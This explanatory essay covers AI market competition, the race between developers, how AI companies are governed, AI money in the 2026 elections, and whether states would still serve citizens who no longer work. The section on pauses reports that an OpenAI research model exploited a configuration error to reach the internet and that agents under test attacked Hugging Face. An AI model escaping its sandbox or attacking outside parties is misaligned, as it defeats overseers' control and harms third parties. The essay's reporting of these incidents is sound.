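In the Harvard Gazette interview *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman argues that most customers will not pay much for the best model. He compares developers to carmakers that raise a car's top speed from 300 to 500 miles an hour. A racing driver would care, but most people would be content with a car that does 100. He adds that switching between ChatGPT and Claude is fairly easy, and that people who use different chatbots don't lose touch with each other, unlike people on different social networks. Developers' valuations and spending nevertheless imply that they expect to take most of the market.

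Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and espionage, where the second-best model may not be good enough. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks this exception could become very large. He wrote in Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* (April 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to dominate the market, while Meta and xAI had fallen behind. Only months earlier, he had wondered whether AI would become a low-margin business like air travel.

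Smith changed his mind partly because of the demand for coding agents and partly because of Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company delayed its wide release. If attackers use the best model available, a bank has to use one at least as good, whatever it costs. Smith expects similar arms races in financial trading, lawsuits, fraud prevention and advertising. In a lawsuit, a slightly better model is worth paying for if it wins the case, and the other side then has the same reason to upgrade.

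Such arms races would increase demand for the best models, but profits would be high only if few companies could supply them. If four developers offered equally good models, a bank could still use their competing offers to bargain for a lower price. Smith's argument is therefore strongest if one or two companies stay ahead, and he acknowledges that Google and Chinese developers might catch up if progress slows. He and Furman differ mainly over how much of the economy consists of contests that a small advantage decides, and nobody has measured that share well enough to settle the question.

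In his Yale speech in November 2026, Michael Barr saw reasons to expect both concentration and competition. He said that the leading companies' advantage "may prove to be unprecedented", according to Asianet Newsable, because AI benefits from economies of scale and scope. He also worried that large businesses could afford to keep investing in advanced systems and would take customers from small ones, so markets for ordinary goods could become more concentrated even if the market for models did not. But he also said that "vigorous competition" had so far kept access to AI fairly broad, The Tribune reports, and that small businesses might meet most of their needs with less advanced models. This last point agrees with Furman and has some support from Epoch AI, which found that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less.

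### What a bust would do

Companies may be spending more on AI than they will ever earn back from customers. Mint's *AI boom*, an opinion article from November 2026, puts planned investment in AI infrastructure at more than $10 trillion and expects only two or three companies to succeed. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a collapse like those of the railway era could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

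In a collapse, developers that rely on outside investors could run out of money, while Google, Microsoft and Amazon could keep paying for data centres out of profits from their other businesses. They could then buy failing rivals, or hire their staff and take over their customers.

But a bust could also make it cheaper for new companies to enter the market. Marciniak points out that infrastructure built during the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s remained valuable after the crash. If bankrupt companies sold their data centres to many different buyers, new developers could rent compute at low prices. If the largest cloud companies bought them all instead, Wheeler's warning would be much more likely to come true.

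### Could automated research make a lead last?

Short leads might matter more if AI takes over AI research. A developer whose model is good at research could build its next model sooner than a rival with a weaker one, and that next model would be even better at research.

Automated research could widen the gap in capability without lengthening the lead in months. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, four months behind. At 14 index points a year, the gap between them is just under 5 points. If automated research tripled the speed of both, the rival would still be four months behind, but the gap would be 14 points, as much as the frontier now gains in a year. A lead that is harmless today could then be decisive, especially in cybersecurity. To lengthen its lead, the leader would need an advantage that the rival could not reproduce four months later, such as exclusive access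 to chips or a secret research method.

Automated research might also speed up progress only for a while. Better AI could suggest more experiments, but large experiments still need compute, and the easiest improvements may come first. The process sustains itself only if each improvement speeds up research enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next.

According to Epoch AI, the top score on the index has risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024, whereas a strong feedback loop should make it curve upwards. This evidence is limited because equal steps on the index may not be equally difficult or valuable. A developer could also use its best model for its own research long before outsiders could test it, so a growing lead might not appear in public scores.

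### Signs of competition and of market power

Some of the most widely reported figures are poor guides to who will keep the profits. Revenue can grow quickly in a competitive market, and prices can fall in a monopolised one. These observations would be more informative:

| Observation | If competition erodes profits | If market power lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a model compared with the cost of running it | Falls close to cost within months of release | Stays well above cost after rivals release similar models |
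| Customers' response to a better or cheaper rival | Many switch | Most stay |
| Lag of open-weight models on private tests | Steady or shrinking | Growing |
| New frontier developers | Can get compute from several suppliers | Depend on a cloud company that sells its own models |
| Profit margins on chips and cloud services | Fall as more suppliers enter | Stay high or rise while developers' margins fall |

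Developers' overall losses are hard to interpret. Goldstein and Salib attribute them mainly to heavy spending on research and growth, which could be needed to keep up with rivals or could be an investment in future dominance. A leading developer that sharply cut its research budget would reveal which. It would soon lose customers in a competitive market, but if it had lasting market power, it could keep them without lowering its prices.

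## What do profit and rivalry lead AI companies to do?

Competition between AI companies may keep prices down, but it also gives each company a reason to go on building more capable models even when all of them would prefer to slow down. Despite that pressure, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in 2026 after accidents, though only for days or weeks.

### The race as a game

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to slow down or continue. If only one continues, it takes customers worth 4 from the other. Each company that continues also creates a risk of accidents, which costs each company 1. The table shows each company's gain or loss compared with both slowing down, with A's result first.

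| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| A continues | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by continuing and 0 by slowing down too. If B continues, A loses 2 by continuing and 5 by slowing down. A therefore continues whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up losing 2, although both would rather have slowed down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

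The race has this form only if a company expects the harm it suffers from its own accidents to be less than both what it would gain by continuing alone and what it would lose by stopping alone. Its rival's accidents don't affect the choice, because it suffers from them either way. If the harm from its own accidents is greater than the gain but less than the loss, each company would stop if it were sure the other would too. Inspections might then be enough to slow both down. A company that expects the harm to be greater than either amount would stop without any agreement.

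Repeated rounds can also make cooperation possible. If A and B agree to slow down and A cheats, A gains 3 once. If B then stops slowing down as well, A loses 2 in every later round, so after two such rounds it is worse off overall. The threat of retaliation fails if A can hide its cheating, if a third company refuses to join, or if one round's lead is enough to win permanently. Anthropic seems to take the last possibility seriously. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company makes automated AI research the core of its business plan in its prospectus and warns investors that it will lose to its rivals without this research.

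Even a company that doesn't care about money can face the dilemma, because it has a reason to stay ahead of rivals it believes are more reckless.

### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy to remove a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, reports that the company replaced the promise with a roadmap of nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and outside review in certain cases. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company raised $30 billion from investors in the same month.

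Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a pause only if it leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is material, according to the newsletter Memorandum. This fits the logic of the game, since a company far ahead of its rivals loses little by stopping. But the median lead on Epoch AI's index has lasted about seven weeks, so Anthropic may seldom hold a lead for long. It is also least likely to have one when the race is closest, which is when companies have the most reason to cut corners.

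Employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in July. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. He argued that "even an extra year or two" for safety work could greatly reduce the danger, as Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed, according to the news agency ANI. Yet neither company offered to slow down alone. thezvi notes that Anthropic commits in its prospectus to admitting outside evaluators, but treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do.

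Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would behave that way, but so would a company that wanted to look responsible and expected no agreement, and we can't tell which is true from statements alone. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei went further and promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, whatever the business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Under that promise, Anthropic itself judges when it is confident enough.

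### What the pauses show

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found, The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In August, Anthropic had announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

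So companies can stop despite competition. But both companies stopped after accidents of their own, when stopping is most likely to be in a company's interest. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since July, when agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another incident could bring lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws. In the example, if a company's loss from its own accidents rose from 1 to 5, it would do better to slow down whatever its rival did. The pauses therefore fit the theory that companies follow their interests, and are weak evidence that a company would stop for the sake of everyone else.

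They also gave up little lead time, since eleven days is less than a quarter of the median lead. OpenAI's rival Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during OpenAI's pause, according to Reuters. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. Three weeks later, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in its internal systems in an earlier review. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

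A long pause in training would be harder to afford. Anthropic had committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases by the time it went public, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It owes $69.8 billion of this within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. It cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts, so pausing would not save it the money. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it could keep selling existing models during a pause. It could therefore survive a pause of several months, unless customers left for better models.

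### Replacing workers or helping them

Competition also affects what AI companies build. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that the people who fund and design machines can choose whether to try to replace workers or make them more useful, and that business has favoured replacement too much. Their examples of disappointing automation include self-service checkouts, which take work from cashiers without raising productivity much.

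For example, a clerk might cost her employer $60,000 a year, with $50,000 in wages and $10,000 in payroll tax and insurance. If software that does her whole job costs $55,000, replacing her saves $5,000, although she would be cheaper than the software without the tax and insurance. The employer could instead buy a $12,000 tool that makes her work worth $20,000 more, for a larger gain of $8,000. But if she can then negotiate a $4,000 raise, the employer keeps only $4,000 of that gain and prefers to replace her.

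The developer has a similar incentive. It could charge the employer up to $60,000 for a complete replacement, but no more than $20,000 for the tool. Worldwide, the prize for replacing workers is the roughly $50 trillion they earn each year.

Even if AI developers would earn more per job by replacing workers entirely, they also have reasons to sell tools that help workers. Workers choose many AI tools themselves, and they don't buy tools to replace themselves. Competition also rewards employers who combine people and machines well. As long as AI makes mistakes that experienced clerks would catch, a firm that gives its clerks good tools may take customers from a firm that dismissed its own.

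But the same product can do both. A coding assistant helps the programmer who uses it and may lead her employer to hire fewer programmers. Companies are also rewarded for helping people only while those people contribute something the machine cannot, so this reply is much stronger for today's AI than for transformative AI.

Surveys of employers somewhat support Acemoglu and Johnson. The New York Review of Books cites one by researchers at Duke University and the Federal Reserve, in which more than 60% of US companies planned to use AI to automate tasks that people were doing. In another, 37% of 750 business leaders said AI had replaced some of their workers in 2023. These surveys are old, and automating a task does not always eliminate a job.

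### Who can overrule management?

A chief executive who wanted to slow AI development, or to build tools that help workers even if that reduced profit, would need the support of whoever can dismiss him. At the largest American developers, ordinary shareholders usually lack that power.

| Developer | Who has the last word | Stock market |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors | Filed confidentially in June 2026, with no date for a listing |
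| Anthropic | A trust that elects most directors, and seven founders with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters | Listed in November 2026 |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with a narrow majority of votes in its parent, Alphabet | Listed since 2004 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority of votes | Listed since 2012 |
| xAI | Elon Musk, with 85% of votes in its owner, SpaceX | SpaceX listed in June 2026 |

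Anthropic has the most complicated arrangement. Its founders vote through Founder LLC, where each has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four of them can therefore decide how Founder LLC casts its 50.1% of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion, but their shares carry almost no votes.

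The trust is a limited check on the founders. A majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive, but the founders can overrule the trust with the support of employees, according to thezvi, who regards the trust as a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety. Founder control ends only after Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row and a 450-day transition has then passed, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board then splits into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would make it hard for a buyer to replace the directors quickly.

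Musk controls SpaceX. CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* reports that he is chief executive and chairman, and that the company's rules push shareholders' legal disputes into arbitration. SpaceX also profits from a rival's growth. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute. That is $15 billion a year, about four fifths of SpaceX's total revenue in 2025.

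OpenAI's structure has already failed once to keep its non-profit board in control. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within a week. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the non-profit foundation kept its power to appoint and remove the company's directors, but largely the same people then sat on both organisations' boards. A stock-market listing might add pressure from investors. OpenAI said in June that it "may be a while" before it lists, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*.

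Protection from shareholders lets founders accept lower profits for the sake of safety, as Anthropic warns investors in its filing, but it also lets them ignore shareholders' objections. Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Founders still have money at stake. Anthropic's seven founders each held more than 240 million ordinary shares or options, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, though they have pledged to give away most of their wealth.

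For now, employees may be a stronger check on AI companies than shareholders are. Anthropic has only about 5,300 employees, and rivals would gladly hire many of them. If AI takes over more of the research, employees' threats to leave will matter less.

### Money in the 2026 elections

A law could change the payoffs of the race. In the example, a penalty of more than 3 for continuing would make slowing down the better choice for each company. AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections to support or oppose stricter laws.

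They gave mainly to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The totals and results in this table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter oversight, with a larger role for states |
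| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The Brockmans gave Leading the Future $25 million, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, according to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Leading the Future's non-profit arm, Build American AI, can run political issue ads without naming its donors. Federal Election Commission records show that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars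 into 2026 election*.

Groups seeking stronger safeguards spent more on federal races than Leading the Future did, $39 million against about $34 million, according to CNBC's count of official filings up to 20 October. UA.News relays the count in *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The totals in the table are higher partly because they run to the end of the campaign.

Leading the Future's better success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. The two networks opposed each other directly in a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, was running for Congress. Think Big spent $8.3 million against him, and Jobs and Democracy spent about $15 million for him. He lost with 35% of the vote to the winner's 39%. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned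 second gift of $25 million to the winning side, NDTV Profit reports.

Money did not reliably buy votes or loyalty. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, a safe state for the party, and she lost. It also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. But a group that wants no new law needs fewer allies than one that wants a law. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so Leading the Future could block them with 41 reliable senators.

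Anthropic's spending is consistent with the game. A company that wants to slow down but fears doing so alone has reason to want a law that also binds its rivals. It might also expect regulation to burden smaller competitors more than itself. Whatever the motive, much of the money behind the debate over how to govern AI came from a few AI fortunes. Musk separately spent more than $445 million on the elections, nearly four times as much as both networks combined. He did not spend it only on AI policy, but the politicians he helped will also make decisions about xAI.

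### The railway comparison

Critics often compare AI companies with the railways of America's Gilded Age, the decades of rapid industrial growth after the Civil War. Someone interviewed by the journalist Derek Thompson argues that railway companies created modern political lobbying and largely bought Congress, trading favours with "friends" in politics and banking. Railway owners could also make decisions for everyone. Angelo (2026) recalls in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that they divided the United States and Canada into four time zones in November 1883. Congress did not write the zones into law until 1918.

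In *Meet the New Bosses, Worse Than the Old Bosses*, Krugman thinks comparing today with the Gilded Age is unfair to the Gilded Age. He argues that today's richest people own more relative to the economy than the railway barons did, and that most of the old limits on the political power of great wealth are gone. AI leaders have access to governments. Sitaraman (2026) reports in *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy* that Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat on either side of President Trump at the G7 summit in June 2026.

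The comparison with railways is weaker in other respects. A farmer with only one railway nearby had to pay its rates, while most chatbot users can switch to another chatbot. The Crédit Mobilier scandal of 1872 revealed that congressmen had bought shares in a railway construction company at a deep discount. By contrast, the midterm spending by AI companies and investors was mostly public and legal, and they spent much of it against each other.

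Voters eventually pushed Congress to regulate the railways, beginning with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, and they restrain AI companies too. By election day, two thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to an exit poll that NDTV Profit cites, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. The two AI networks had already drawn back by then, putting only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to HR News.

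## Would governments still serve citizens whose work they no longer need?

Voters can restrain AI companies only if governments listen to voters. Several writers on AI doubt that governments would keep listening once machines did most of the work.

### Need as a source of leverage

The argument is that governments need people to pay taxes, keep the economy running and serve in the army, so people can ask for something in return, such as schools, pensions or the vote. Once automation removes that need, public services and rights would depend on the goodwill of whoever is in power, or on laws and elections that still bind them.

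*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) finds historical support for the first two steps. It draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. States competing economically needed educated workers, and states at war needed motivated soldiers, so they had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers and clerks, who can refuse an order.

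A government might not stop needing its citizens in every way at once. It could fund itself by taxing AI companies while still relying on human soldiers, whose families it could not safely neglect.

### Two versions of the argument

Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares AI to oil. Both take a lot of capital to exploit, a few companies and states control them, and the owners can earn a fortune without employing many people. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that gets most of its revenue from natural resources and little from taxing its people's work.

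Drago and Laine argue that governments pay for schools largely because educated people earn more and pay more tax. If tax revenue came from AI companies instead, governments would get no return on schools. Drago and Laine say nobody in power would then have a reason to pay for human teachers, even though many parents would still want them. They expect the resource curse to be worse with AI than with oil. Oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, and they have some reason to develop other industries because oil runs out.

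Kulveit and colleagues describe a wider process that involves the economy, culture and the state. People influence all three deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company. They also have influence because none of the three can function without them. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken, and losing influence in one area causes losses in another. A company that replaces its workers with AI might use the profits to lobby for looser rules and make replacement seem normal, which would let it replace more workers.

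The two accounts differ over who ends up with power. In Drago and Laine's account, the people who own or govern AI neglect everyone else, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think those people could lose control too, even if nobody planned it, because organisations that let AI make decisions would outperform those that insisted on human review. Politicians might still pass laws but rely on AI to draft and explain them.

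They also disagree about income. Drago and Laine expect most people to become unable to support themselves unless someone intervenes. Kulveit and colleagues think people could instead grow richer while losing influence, though they might become poor if AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Drago and Laine hope that strong institutions can share out the income from AI, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state which pays everyone's income has leverage over citizens who no longer have any over it. They also write that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

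### Why rulers share power

Both versions rest on older theories about why the powerful give anything up. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that rich elites let poor people vote, even though they could expect higher taxes as a result, because they feared revolution and could not make a believable promise to share their wealth while they kept all the power. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% by 1927.

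Suppose a poor family earns 10 a year. After a revolution it would have 13 a year. Under democracy it would have 15, because voters would tax the rich and pay each poor family 5. The elite could pay the 5 without sharing power, but it has a reason to do so only in years when the poor can revolt. If that is one year in five, the payments average 1 a year and the family can expect about 11. That is less than the 13 it would get by revolting, so the elite has to offer the vote to prevent a revolution. If the poor can revolt in four years out of five, the family can expect about 14 from payments alone, and the elite keeps its power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

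If AI made revolt impossible in every year, the elite in this model would neither pay nor share power. Their choice depends on people's ability to overpower the state, so automating the army would matter more than automating factories. But the model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once people have it, so it is better at explaining how people gained the vote than at predicting whether they would keep it.

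Acemoglu and Robinson also consider explanations that depend less on fear. Elites may have come to believe in wider rights, rival factions may have wanted new supporters, or the middle class may have pushed for reform. They accept that all three probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but think the threat of revolution was the main reason poorer people gained the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. If changed beliefs also mattered, people without leverage have somewhat better prospects than the model implies.

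*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) starts from the size of a leader's winning coalition, the group of supporters the leader cannot do without. A dictator who needs 1,000 people can give each of them $1 million out of $1 billion. A president who needs 50 million voters could give each only $20 from the same sum, so she does better to spend it on clean water or roads that everyone can use.

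Their model limits a government's spending to its revenue. With the tax rate written as t, the limit is:

R + N·t·f(g) ≥ p·g + W·z

R is revenue that requires little work from citizens, such as oil income or foreign aid. N is the number of residents. Each produces f(g), which rises with the amount of public goods, g. On the spending side, p is the price of public goods, W is the size of the winning coalition, and z is the private reward each member receives.

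Some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, make people more productive but also help them organise a revolt. A ruler who feels threatened can suppress these freedoms or try to win people over with better services. If suppression reduces what people produce by a tenth, a government that gets all its revenue from taxes loses a tenth of it, while one that gets 90% of its revenue from oil loses only 1%. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's tests, governments with oil income or aid responded to revolutionary pressure by cutting public goods, and were more likely to become more authoritarian. Governments without such income tended to provide more public goods and to democratise.

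The evidence for the underlying theory is disputed. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the 2003 book that set out the theory used a statistical method that biased the results by omitting relevant variables.

In this model, tax from highly automated AI companies would count towards R. But a president who had to win half the vote would still have a reason to provide public goods, even if AI companies paid for everything. The danger is greater where a leader needs few supporters to stay in power, or where AI would reduce the number needed.

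### Does oil hinder democracy?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the oil part of the argument on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's political system from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic) and measured its reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of the economy. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD group of rich countries, and how democratic the country had been five years earlier.

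A rise in oil exports of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much countries differ) went with a fall of 0.49 points over five years. Dependence on oil as heavy as Nigeria's or Kuwait's in 1995 went with a fall of 1.5 points. The effect was much smaller in richer countries. For a country of 20 million people, the model predicts that new oil exports of $10 billion a year would lead to a fall of 0.93 points if income per head were $800, but only 0.16 if it were $8,000. Exports of food and other crops, which employ more people and bring the state less revenue, had no such harmful effect.

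Ross suggests three reasons why oil wealth may hinder democracy. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for police and soldiers, and it makes a country richer without the education and specialised work that tend to produce democracy. The link between taxes and democracy is uncertain. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand accountable government.

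Oil-rich countries may also have something else in common, such as a colonial history, that makes them less democratic. Researchers can reduce this problem with fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with itself at other times. When Ross used this method, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect, though neither did most of his other variables.

Haber and Menaldo relied mainly on such comparisons in a 2011 study with data from 1800 to 2006. They found no evidence that oil hinders democracy, and judged that 45 of 53 resource-reliant countries were unharmed or had benefited. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, object that most of those countries became more democratic only because the whole world did, and that countries without oil made much more progress.

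Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, still with fixed effects, but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at nearly the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil income became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with at least $100 of oil income per person. With a threshold of $500, the rate was five times as high. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began to collect profits that had gone to foreign companies.

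Ross was defending his own earlier finding, but his co-authored reply explains why studies of different periods disagree. It has not ended the dispute. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and rights. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and dictatorships there were more likely to democratise if they had oil.

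There is a fairly good case that oil has helped dictatorships survive since about 1980, but a much weaker one that it destroys established democracies. People in today's rich democracies would need to know whether AI could have that second effect.

If Andersen and Ross are right, it also matters whether the profits from AI go to companies or to the government. An AI company that paid little tax would be powerful, but the government would still need revenue from its citizens. If the government taxed away most of the company's profits, it would be in the position of an oil state after 1980. A tax meant to share the gains from AI could therefore make the government less dependent on the people the tax was supposed to help.

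AI differs from oil in other ways. An oil field keeps much of its value even if its owner does nothing, but a model loses value as soon as rivals release better ones. AI companies also sell to people and businesses at home, while oil states sell mainly to foreigners. A government that taxed AI companies' domestic sales would still have some interest in its citizens having money to spend, until businesses and the state became the main customers.

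### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their states do not need them. Figures from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, quoted by Drago and Laine, contradict this for Oman. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children there fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources from 1995 to 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s.

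Rulers with similar incomes therefore treated their people very differently. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend oil money on the population when they fear revolt, as Oman's did. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory and implies that oil income allows a ruler to neglect people but does not make him do so. Drago and Laine doubt that the fear of revolt would continue to protect people under AI.

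Norway is the most encouraging example. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue. The country's sovereign wealth fund invests the proceeds for citizens, and held more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, when Drago and Laine wrote. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points out that before Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials, working courts and a critical press. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

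Norway shows that institutions built beforehand can keep control of sudden wealth. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, and most of the state's revenue still comes from sources other than oil. Norway's institutions have not been tested under a state that needs almost nothing from its people.

### Who pays for the US government

The United States is far from living on AI. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* gives these federal receipts for October 2025 to April 2026:

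| Source | Billions of dollars | Share of receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 1,760 | 53% |
| Payroll taxes | 1,071 | 32% |
| Corporate income taxes | 197 | 6% |
| Customs duties | 190 | 6% |
| Other | 102 | 3% |

Income and payroll taxes together provide 85% of federal receipts, but some of that income tax is on dividends and other returns on capital. Tax withheld at source, mostly from pay, is a better estimate of the share from work. It came to $2,228 billion, or 67%, though this leaves out what self-employed people pay and includes some tax on pensions. Federal receipts for the full fiscal year were $5.40 trillion, according to WAM's *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026), so taxes on work probably brought in around $3.6 trillion.

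Automation would reduce this revenue before anything replaced it. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which models the effect on government budgets, notes that governments tax labour more heavily than capital, so a fall in labour's share of income worsens the deficit. Suppose workers receive 60 of a national income of 100 and pay 30% in tax, while owners receive 40 and pay 15%. The government collects 24. If workers' income falls to 30 and owners' rises to 70, it collects 19.5. Making up the loss would require higher tax rates or 23% growth in national income.

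The source of the money would also change. In the example, owners' share of the tax bill rises from a quarter to more than half. A government that now taxes well over 100 million workers might come to depend on a handful of AI companies, which could bargain in ways that a single worker cannot. They could threaten to build their next data centres abroad, or offer steady payments in return for protection from competitors. The companies would gain some of the leverage that workers lost.

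### Pensioners, constitutions and other motives

Governments already provide well for millions of people whose work they don't need. The United States spends more on Social Security, which mainly supports retired people, than the $1.36 trillion it paid in interest on its debt in fiscal 2026, WAM reports. Pensioners protect this spending by voting.

Defenders of the leverage argument can reply that pensioners have already paid in, and that the workers who support them have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves. Pensioners also live in an economy that still needs most adults to work. Their example shows that votes can protect people outside work, but no country has tested this with nearly its whole population out of work. In that case, however, people without jobs would be a large majority of voters, unlike pensioners.

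Constitutions might protect that majority. Acemoglu and Robinson expect it to be difficult to exclude people from politics once they can vote and have formed parties. But a constitution needs people to enforce it. If a president ignores a court ruling, the outcome depends on whether officials and soldiers obey the president or the court. A president with AI that followed his or her orders would no longer need their obedience, though AI that followed the law might be harder to corrupt than a frightened official.

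Officials also care about more than revenue, including their beliefs, reputations and families. Drago and Laine argue that competition would override these motives, because a state that paid its people an income from AI taxes could fall behind states that didn't. How far it fell behind would depend on how much it spent. Suppose a state that reinvests everything grows by 20% a year, and one that spends a tenth of its output on its citizens grows by 18%. After 20 years, the first economy would be 40% larger than the second. That is a real disadvantage, but many countries survive beside neighbours whose economies are larger by much more than that. The generous state's economy would also have grown to 27 times its original size, so it could keep everyone comfortable on a much smaller share of its output.

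A little goodwill might be enough to prevent poverty, unless land and energy became so scarce that necessities stayed expensive. Goodwill is less likely to preserve people's power, because rulers who share power can lose office no matter how rich the country is.

People whom the economy no longer needs might also rebel. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they would have more redundant and discontented citizens, and autonomous machines that they cannot threaten with prison. Drago and Laine, however, expect surveillance and cheap armed drones to make revolts easier to detect and defeat. The outcome of a revolt would depend heavily on whether the machines reliably obey the government and on who else has them.

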